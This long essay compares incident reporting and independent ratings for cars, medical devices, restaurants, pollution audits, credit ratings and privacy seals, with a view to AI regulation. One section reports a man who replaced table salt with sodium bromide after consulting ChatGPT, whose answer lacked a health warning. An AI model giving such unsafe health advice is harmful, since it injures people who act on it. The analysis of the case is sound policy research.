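A flaw report can include the exact prompts, so the developer can try to reproduce the fault, which is much harder with a user's vague memory of a conversation. The proposal shares a weakness with the CFPB's database, because AI makes it easy to produce plausible but worthless reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for bug reports after a flood of worthless ones, many written with AI. A central body would need enough experts to sort the reports. A tendency to give bad advice is also harder to fix reliably than a security hole, and it may come back with the next model.

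### Crashes involving automated driving

Cars have the longest mandatory record of incidents involving AI. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and the more advanced systems that do all the driving. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies' names.

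The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. Carmakers reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. Companies testing or running more advanced systems reported 130, 62 of them from Waymo. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these figures because it didn't know how many miles each system had driven. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other carmakers find out only if a customer tells them. Tesla would therefore report more crashes than a rival with an equally safe system.

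Researchers can calculate crash rates from crash reports when they know the mileage. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo combined crash reports with the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human driver. They estimated in 2025 that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Waymo has an interest in this result, but outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage. Nobody can calculate such rates for Level 2 systems without knowing how far people drive with them switched on.

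The order has also helped change products. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo over 22 incidents, some of which the company had reported under the order. Several cars had hit gates, chains and other objects that a competent driver would avoid. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars, though it had already updated it.

Companies still control much of what NHTSA learns. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet, which Cruise left out of its reports to NHTSA. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. Video of the crash made the omission easier to prove. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting crashes months late. Tesla also asks NHTSA to withhold its crash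 descriptions as confidential, so readers can count the crashes but often cannot see what went wrong.

Changes to reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring them to report Level 2 crashes in which the only reportable outcome was a towed car. The number of reported crashes could then fall even if the cars were no safer.

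### Adverse events from AI medical devices

US medical-device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The duty covers AI devices, and the FDA publishes the reports. A study by Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) in *npj Digital Medicine* linked 943 reports to the 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through its main route between 2010 and 2023. More than 90% of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor. Most of the other devices had no reports.

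Perhaps most AI devices are very safe, or perhaps their failures often go unnoticed. A wrong glucose reading is easy to notice, because the patient can feel ill and repeat the test. If software fails to flag a tumour on a scan, the hospital may not discover the cancer until years later, and the radiologist who also missed it may get the blame. The FDA's form makes failures harder to detect because it covers malfunctions and injuries to individual patients. An AI system can work exactly as designed and still be less accurate for one group of patients, or lose accuracy as a hospital's equipment changes. Someone has to compare many results to notice such failures.

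David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 reports about AI devices. Only 7% described problems with how people had used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself. Device makers look for broken equipment, so they may well miss cases in which a doctor or patient misunderstood a correct output. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because users decide what to do with each answer.

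### A chatbot that gives bad medical advice

In 2025 a medical journal described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic when taken regularly. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. He spent three weeks in hospital, where doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

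People must notice a harm before they can report it. The man knew he was ill, but many people would not realise that a chatbot had harmed them. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to ignore a cancerous lump, that person feels reassured and may learn of the mistake only after the cancer has spread.

The next step, tracing the harm to the product, nearly failed. The man blamed his neighbour and did not at first mention the bromide. He explained what he had done only after treatment had improved his condition. His doctors never saw the original conversation, but they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, and its answer mentioned bromide without a specific health warning. This made his account plausible but could not show what the chatbot had told him. A crashed car leaves wreckage and often video, but a chatbot's answer may disappear when the user deletes the conversation, and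 a later model may answer differently.

Even a patient who suspects the chatbot has no obvious place to file a report. Under US law, a general-purpose chatbot not sold for diagnosis or treatment is usually not a medical device, so its maker does not have to report the injury to the FDA. The poisoning of one man falls far below California's and New York's reporting thresholds. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models might cover his case if he lived there, but only if the developer learned of it and accepted that its model had probably contributed. The bromide case became public because his doctors wrote an article about it.

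A hypothetical example shows how few harms might be reported. Suppose a chatbot's advice harms 1,000 people. Half of them notice, a tenth of those suspect the chatbot, and a twentieth of those report it. That leaves two or three reports, and if the developer, the FTC and a state attorney general each received only one, none of them would have reason to see a pattern.

Making the complaint form easier to find would help only people who already suspect the chatbot. Even if all 50 of them reported it, the other 950 people would not appear in the reports. Doctors could identify some of them by asking patients about chatbots as routinely as they ask about supplements. Developers could find others by searching conversations for users who return to say that the advice made them worse, although this would mean examining sensitive health data. No law yet clearly requires doctors or developers to make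 these checks.

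## Independent ratings and what they change

A rater can test a product without waiting for someone to be harmed and complain. Publishing the results can raise quality, either because buyers switch to better products or because makers improve theirs to avoid a bad grade.

Suppose two restaurants each serve 1,000 people a month. The clean one makes one customer ill and the dirty one makes five ill. If 400 people move from the dirty restaurant to the clean one because of a rating, the expected number of illnesses falls from 6 to 4.4 a month. If the dirty restaurant instead becomes as clean as the other, the number falls to 2, and even customers who ignore the rating benefit, as they do when food is reformulated.

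Makers are more likely to improve if they expect buyers to switch in response to ratings, and buyers in several markets do switch. *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* (Kim and Martin, 2021) cites research in which hospitals lost patients after a public report showed they had high death rates from heart surgery. In other studies it cites, nursing homes gained residents when their ratings rose, and colleges received about 1% more applications for each place they climbed in a well-known ranking.

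Buyers can still misread a rating. San Francisco's inspectors score restaurants out of 100, and nearly all score above 70. Kim and Martin asked 1,149 Californians how many restaurants in each score range had a high-risk violation. They greatly overestimated the safety of low-scoring restaurants and underestimated the safety of top-scoring ones. Kim and Martin estimated that people would have paid an average of $2.87 less for a meal if they had understood the scores. Explaining how the scores were distributed closed less than a third of that gap.

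### Why some of the cleanest restaurants hid their grades

We would expect restaurants with good grades to publish them voluntarily, because diners would then pay them more. Suppose restaurants with grades A, B, C and D are equally common, and diners would pay $40, $30, $20 and $10 for a meal at each. If nobody posts a grade, diners pay the average, $25, so A restaurants can gain $15 by posting. Once they do, the average for the rest falls to $20, and B restaurants can gain $10 by posting. The average then falls to $15, and C restaurants can gain $5, which leaves only D restaurants without a posted grade.

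If posting a grade costs the equivalent of $6 a meal, restaurants with a C won't post theirs either. The theory still predicts that no restaurant will hide its grade if a rival displays a worse one.

Maricopa County in Arizona provided a test in October 2011, when it introduced voluntary restaurant grades. Inspectors arrived unannounced and, before starting, asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a grade. If the manager agreed, the county posted the grade online. Otherwise the website showed "not participating", although anyone could still work out the grade from the listed violations.

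*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants accepted a grade at only 58% of inspections. The rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D, which broadly fits the theory. But 49% of the hidden grades would have been As, so a diner who assumed that an ungraded restaurant was dirty would often have been wrong. The cleanest A restaurants also disclosed their grades less often than other A restaurants, at 60% of inspections compared with 67%.

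Managers had to decide whether to disclose before they knew the result, and fear of a bad surprise may have deterred some. That fear does not explain the behaviour of the cleanest restaurants, because their past results varied less than those of the A restaurants that disclosed. Bederson and colleagues favour countersignalling as the explanation. A job applicant with a glowing reference may leave good exam results off a CV, because mentioning them would suggest that the applicant needs them. Similarly, a restaurant with excellent online reviews may stand out more by not displaying the same A as its merely good competitors.

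Jin told the American Economic Association in *When less is more* (2018) that mixing graded and ungraded restaurants could confuse diners and defeat the purpose of the policy. The grades also had no obvious effect on hygiene. Violations per inspection had been falling since 2007 and did not visibly fall faster when grading began.

### The dispute over Los Angeles restaurant grades

From January 1998, Los Angeles County required restaurants to display a grade card in the window, which made grades much harder to hide. The county acted after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens in November 1997. Cities within the county could choose whether to adopt the rule, and most did within a year.

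Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), reported three effects of restaurant hygiene grades. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

The hospital result mattered most, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more lenient. Jin and Leslie calculated that the drop in illness was too large to be explained only by customers switching to cleaner restaurants, so they concluded that restaurants had improved. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers examined.

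Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the problem with Jin and Leslie's study while designing a trial of restaurant grading near Seattle, and they describe it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. That comparison is valid only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without grading.

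Ho and colleagues collected hospital data back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California, including Los Angeles, and peaked around 1994. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with measures such as testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region. Northern California had no similar fall because it had not had the outbreak.

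The table shows reported salmonella infections per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues then applied the 2003 model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998. None had changed its policy during the period, although San Diego and Riverside had been grading restaurants for decades. The model still estimated that mandatory grade cards had cut food-related admissions in the other southern counties by about 24%, compared with 27% in a rerun for Los Angeles.

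The model also had a statistical fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, to remove any change in how often people went to hospital. The calculation should be:

effect of grading = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

Food-related admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, and other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both, so the effect is close to zero when the rest of Southern California is the comparison group. But the 2003 model assumed that both kinds of admission followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. Averaging a fall and a rise produced a nearly flat line, which made the fall in Los Angeles look exceptional. That model gives a drop of about 24% on the same data.

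In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argued that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might also have affected neighbouring counties. If restaurant chains raised standards in all their Southern California branches, for example, a comparison with those counties would hide the rule's benefit.

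Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the benefit would have had to spread across ten counties and 55,000 square miles, and reach full strength in all of them in the first three months of 1998. Inspectors could not have visited most of the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles by then. Adding two earlier years of data showed that Los Angeles and Northern California were already following different trends before grading began. Spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on comparing neighbouring areas.

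The outbreak explains the evidence much better than spillovers do, because infections had been falling since 1994. According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie agreed that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy. The 20% figure is therefore no longer good evidence that grading affected health, though it may still have done so.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result is still evidence that diners responded to the cards. The rise in scores is harder to interpret, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors as the cause.

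### A randomised trial near Seattle

King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant ratings in 2017. For *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020), Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias persuaded the county to introduce the ratings in four regions in random order, so that the regions still waiting could serve as a comparison. The researchers also arranged for a separate team of inspectors to observe restaurants for 18 months without grading them or reporting what they saw.

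The restaurant ratings had no appreciable effect on illness, hospital admissions or food handling. The data were compatible with at most a 7% fall in reported illness, so a small benefit remains possible, but one as large as 20% is unlikely. The trial covered only one county, and its rating system differed from the letter grades used elsewhere.

The ratings appeared to change how the county's own inspectors recorded violations. The inspectors recorded fewer of the high-risk violations that counted towards a rating, but about as many of the low-risk violations that did not count. The separate team saw no improvement in restaurants, so the inspectors had probably become more reluctant to record violations that would hurt a restaurant's rating. That reluctance would raise ratings even without any improvement in the kitchens.

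The county also confirmed more outbreaks of food poisoning after ratings began. The window signs carried a code linking to instructions for reporting illness, which may have helped the county identify outbreaks, but news coverage of the launch may also have helped.

Evidence from New York City is more favourable. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared the city with the rest of the state before and after the city introduced letter grades in 2010. Salmonella infections in the city fell by an extra 5.3% a year relative to the earlier trend. But the city also changed its inspection schedule and increased the risk of fines, so the grades may not have caused the fall.

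Infections also fell faster than before in the counties around New York City, by 7.5% a year compared with 8.8% in the city. This resembles the Los Angeles comparison. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from eating in cleaner city restaurants. Such spillovers are more plausible here than across Southern California because hundreds of thousands of people travel into the city to work, but a regional cause such as safer eggs or poultry would produce the same pattern.

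### Crash tests and deaths on the road

The evidence for crash tests is better, because researchers can compare a car's grade with what happens to people in real crashes. In 2011 Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied cars hit on the driver's side. Drivers of cars rated "good", the top grade in the institute's side test, were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor", after allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

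IIHS was checking its own test, but others have found similar links. In 1994 Charles Kahane of the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, analysed head-on collisions between cars with different scores in the government's crash test, comparing the two drivers in each collision. When the cars weighed the same and both drivers wore seat belts, the driver of the better-scoring car had a 20–25% lower risk of dying.

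In Sweden, Anders Kullgren and colleagues (2010) found that people in cars rated five stars by Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, had a 68% lower risk of fatal injury than people in two-star cars. Their risk of injury of any severity was only 10% lower. The stars are therefore a better guide to the chance of surviving a serious crash than to the chance of avoiding a minor injury.

Crash-test grades therefore contain real information about safety. It is harder to measure how much safer they have made cars, because laws and technology improved over the same decades. But carmakers plainly respond to the grades, and Fortune (2024) reports that they often change their cars to meet IIHS's criteria. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) describes how BMW and Ford recently modified the headlights of the X3 and Explorer, after which both models qualified for the institute's top award. The award covered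 only cars built after the change, so a used-car buyer would need to check the date of manufacture.

A test that every car passes gives carmakers no further reason to improve, so raters need to raise their standards. For 2026, IIHS required a "good" result in one of its frontal crash tests for either of its awards. Previously, "acceptable" was enough for the lower award. The Hyundai Palisade earned the top award in May 2026 after doing better in that test, according to IIHS (2026).

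### Rating driver assistance

Raters of new technology have to decide what to measure before they have years of injury data. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of partial driving automation (Level 2), which the driver must supervise. The ratings covered how well each system kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse. IIHS rated one of the 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

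The engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, looked away from the road and held a foam block the size of a phone. They also unfastened seat belts and ignored the car's warnings. The main requirements were specific:

| Area | What the system should do | Systems that fully met the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect when the driver's eyes are off the road or hands are not ready to steer | 0 of 14 |
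| Attention reminders | Give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third or begin slowing within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedure | Begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive | 1 of 14 |
| Lane changes | Wait for the driver to start or confirm them | 12 of 14 |
| Other safety features | Refuse to run if the driver is unbelted or has switched off emergency braking or lane-departure prevention | 3 of 14 |

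The overall grade hides large differences. General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet every emergency requirement, but IIHS rated its driver monitoring poor and its overall safeguards marginal. Detailed results are more useful to engineers because they show what to fix. IIHS pointed out that in each area at least one system had performed well, so the solutions already existed.

Mercedes-Benz objected, in a statement carried by Claims Journal, that the IIHS ratings assessed safeguards against misuse and not how well the systems performed. IIHS had designed them that way, and said there was little evidence that partial automation made driving safer. But a "good" rating would mean that a system was hard to misuse, and a driver who took it to mean that the car could drive itself well would trust it too much.

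Software updates also make these ratings outdated. IIHS tested two Tesla systems with software that predated a December 2023 recall, and it warned that updates could change the grades. It expected carmakers to improve quickly, but in January 2026 its results page still listed only the original 14 systems, so buyers could not tell from it whether newer versions were better.

### Improving only what the rater measures

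Makers can raise a rating by improving only what the rater measures. In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars in response. In 2016 IIHS repeated the test on the passenger's side with seven small SUVs that had been rated "good" on the driver's side. Only one would have been rated "good" on the passenger's side, and the Toyota RAV4 would have been rated "poor".

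The test had still improved protection for drivers. Buyers were wrong only if they assumed passengers were equally safe. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and rated 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested "good".

Volkswagen's diesel cars were much worse, because the improvement lasted only as long as the test. Their software detected an official emissions test from clues such as how the steering wheel moved, and switched the pollution controls fully on. In ordinary driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the deception by using portable equipment to measure emissions from two of the company's models on public roads.

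Hospitals and surgeons can also improve their scores by choosing whom to treat. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the expected rate falls to 1%, although the surgeon is no more skilled and the rejected patients may die without an operation.

In the early 1990s, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, which supporters took as evidence that surgery had improved. But no adjustment can account for everything a surgeon sees in a patient. In a survey in Pennsylvania, which also published results, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients.

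David Dranove and colleagues (2003) avoided part of this problem by studying elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards. Surgeons shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had worse outcomes. The researchers concluded that, at least in the short term, the report cards had done more harm than good. A falling death rate among surgical patients could not have shown this harm, because it left out the people surgeons turned away.

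### Tests that are harder to game

A rater can make selective improvement less profitable by keeping makers uncertain about what it will test. Suppose strengthening each side of a car costs $30, and a good grade is worth $100 per car to the maker. If the rater always tests the driver's side, a maker that cares only about its grade strengthens only that side. If the rater picks a side at random once the car is on sale, strengthening each side is worth $50 on average, which is more than the $30 it costs, so the maker strengthens both.

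Random tests can also give makers too little incentive to repair any one weak point. If the rater tests one of ten weak points, each $30 repair is worth only $10 on average, so the same maker repairs none. The rater would then need to test several points at once or make a bad grade more costly. Changing the test every year also makes it harder to compare old and new products.

Unannounced visits prevent a restaurant from cleaning up just for an inspection. King County based each rating on up to four unannounced inspections and adjusted for differences in strictness between inspection areas. These are sensible precautions, but the trial did not compare them with a simpler system, so it cannot show how much gaming they prevented. Unannounced visits also don't address the problem of inspectors who are reluctant to record violations. King County's separate observers were useful because their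 records did not affect any restaurant's rating.

Unannounced tests would not have stopped Volkswagen either, because its software could recognise a laboratory test whenever it took place. Testing products in normal use makes this kind of cheating harder. In 2017 the European Union began requiring new car models to pass an emissions test on public roads. The first version of the test let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, but roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from diesel cars approved under the new rules.

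A better design for hospital ratings is to count everyone who arrives with a heart attack, as Dranove and colleagues did. If a surgeon refused to operate on a very sick patient and the patient died, the death would still count in the hospital's results. The hospital could still try to send such patients elsewhere, so the rater would have to follow them after a transfer.

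## Who pays the rater, and how that changes the verdict

King County's restaurant inspectors recorded fewer violations once a violation could hurt a restaurant's rating, even though restaurants couldn't hire or dismiss them. Credit-rating agencies, financial auditors and most certifiers, by contrast, work under the issuer-pays model, in which the firm under review chooses and pays the rater. A strict rater can then lose customers to a more generous one.

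Money is only one way for a firm to influence a rater. Full independence requires four separate conditions:

- **Choice:** someone other than the firm picks the rater.
- **Payment:** the rater's income does not depend on the firm or the verdict.
- **Evidence:** the rater can get the evidence it needs without the firm controlling access.
- **Publication:** the rater can publish a bad verdict without the firm's permission.

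A rater can meet some of these conditions and fail others:

| Rater | Who chooses it | Who pays | Main source of evidence | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS crash tests | IIHS picks the cars | Insurers | Cars it buys from dealers | IIHS |
| Credit-rating agency before 2008 | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Information from the issuer | The agency, but an issuer could seek early opinions and drop the harshest agency |
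| TRUSTe privacy seal | Website | Website | Mostly the website's own account | TRUSTe, but a site that failed could simply show no seal |
| Energy Star label in 2010 | US government | Taxpayers | Manufacturer's own figures | US government |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | Factory | Factory | Measurements on dates arranged in advance | The auditor had to report to the regulator |

AI evaluators also have trouble getting evidence, because they often need the developer's cooperation. Under New York City's law, companies usually hire the auditors who check hiring tools.

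### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

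The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

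Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a new scheme for two years. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
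- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A team could audit up to 15 plants a year, or 45 visits. If all its plants were in the scheme, it could expect about nine repeat checks. A team that regularly wrote false reports would therefore almost certainly be caught, although a single false report might go unnoticed.

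The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that their work might be checked. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75–100% of the permitted level, where the engineers found only 19%. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one just below the limit, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

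The new scheme cut these false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants in the new scheme, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued, since auditors in the new scheme still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme than at plants in the old one. For one of the pollutants, organic waste that uses up the oxygen in rivers, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

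Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

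The size of the average effect also depends on a few plants that polluted heavily under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

The experiment tested the changes only as a package, so it does not show whether changing who pays would work by itself. The researchers doubted that it would. Auditors could keep the higher fee and still write false reports if there were no repeat checks. Even with checks, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers unless they were assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without it.

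More frequent government inspections seemed to achieve less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports preliminary results from a parallel experiment that raised inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

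A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Until the early 1970s, investors paid rating agencies for ratings. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. John Jiang and colleagues (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit. This is good evidence that who paid affected the ratings, although it does not prove which ratings were more accurate.

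By 2006 the agencies were earning large fees from mortgage-backed securities, which pass the payments from thousands of home loans on to investors. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day that year. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

Bad forecasting was partly to blame, because the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest conflicts of interest also mattered. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed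 more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

Rating agencies competed for the business of bond issuers, who wanted high ratings. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) cites research showing that bond ratings became less accurate when this competition increased. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the agencies required issuers to pay upfront. An agency then lost less money if an issuer disliked its opinion and went elsewhere, but issuers still chose which agency to use.

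### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. The study used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, gave each a unique email address to see whether spam followed, and tested downloads for spyware.

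Edelman found that among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of those without it. His figures imply that about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

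Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied mainly on websites' descriptions of their own practices and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 user complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a website to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings after an early draft circulated. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Its standards covered privacy, so a site could follow them and still send far too much email. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that users treat such seals as a general sign of good business practices. If so, even an accurate privacy seal could lead people to trust a site too much.

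A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, also charged the websites it certified, but it checked them more thoroughly. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few sites, we can't be confident that the seal marked more trustworthy ones, but the result suggests that a certifier can charge the firms it certifies without being as lax as TRUSTe. The checks were slow, though. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

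In November 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe put the missed reviews at less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

TRUSTe paid $200,000, which consumer groups called far too low to deter future violations. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* quotes the FTC's reply that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had received for the reviews it didn't do. But a certifier that expects to lose only part of its fees for skipped reviews has little financial reason to do them.

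### Energy Star's petrol-powered alarm clock

A rater can fail even if manufacturers neither choose nor pay it. Energy Star is the US government's label for energy-efficient products. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the programme had failed a test in which GAO investigators applied for the label using invented companies.

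GAO investigators submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, which approved 15, rejected two and did not respond about the other three, according to GAO's *Energy Star Program*. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock. Another was a "room air cleaner", which the Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label* describes as an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached. Fox News reported that the government approved the air cleaner in 11 days. Real businesses asked to buy products from two of the fake companies.

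The Day's *GAO gets Energy Star approval for phony products* quotes the investigators as saying that Energy Star did not verify the energy savings manufacturers reported. The program asked for outside certification of only four of the fake products.

Since 2011, Energy Star has required manufacturers to send products to a recognised laboratory and have an outside certifier review the results. Certifiers also retest a sample of approved models each year. This gives Energy Star better evidence, but manufacturers pay for it, which creates a new conflict of interest. The change was probably still worthwhile, because a laboratory now has to measure a product's energy use before the product can carry the label.

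### Why sellers may prefer an inaccurate rater

Sellers can profit from a rater's mistakes even if the rater isn't corrupt. Suppose two headphone makers sell equally good products. An accurate rater gives both the same score, so they have to compete on price. A careless rater might by chance give one a 95 and the other an 85, and the maker with the higher score can then charge more.

Shapiro and Vu tested this with 152 students in Vietnam. In each round, two sellers offered products to two buyers, who could not see the products' quality. Some sellers could buy an accurate certificate. Others could buy one designed to show the true quality between 50% and 90% of the time and a random score from the same range otherwise. Sellers could hide a result they disliked.

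Average seller profits were higher with inaccurate certification, and the difference was much larger when the products were similar:

| Range of product quality | Seller profit, accurate certification | Seller profit, inaccurate certification |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| 80–100 | 45.8 | 64.1 |

Sellers bought accurate certificates more often and so spent more on fees, but the fees do not fully explain the difference in their profits. When quality ranged from 80 to 100, sellers earned more with inaccurate certification even before fees. Buyers earned significantly less with it, and sellers and buyers together earned less than with no certification.

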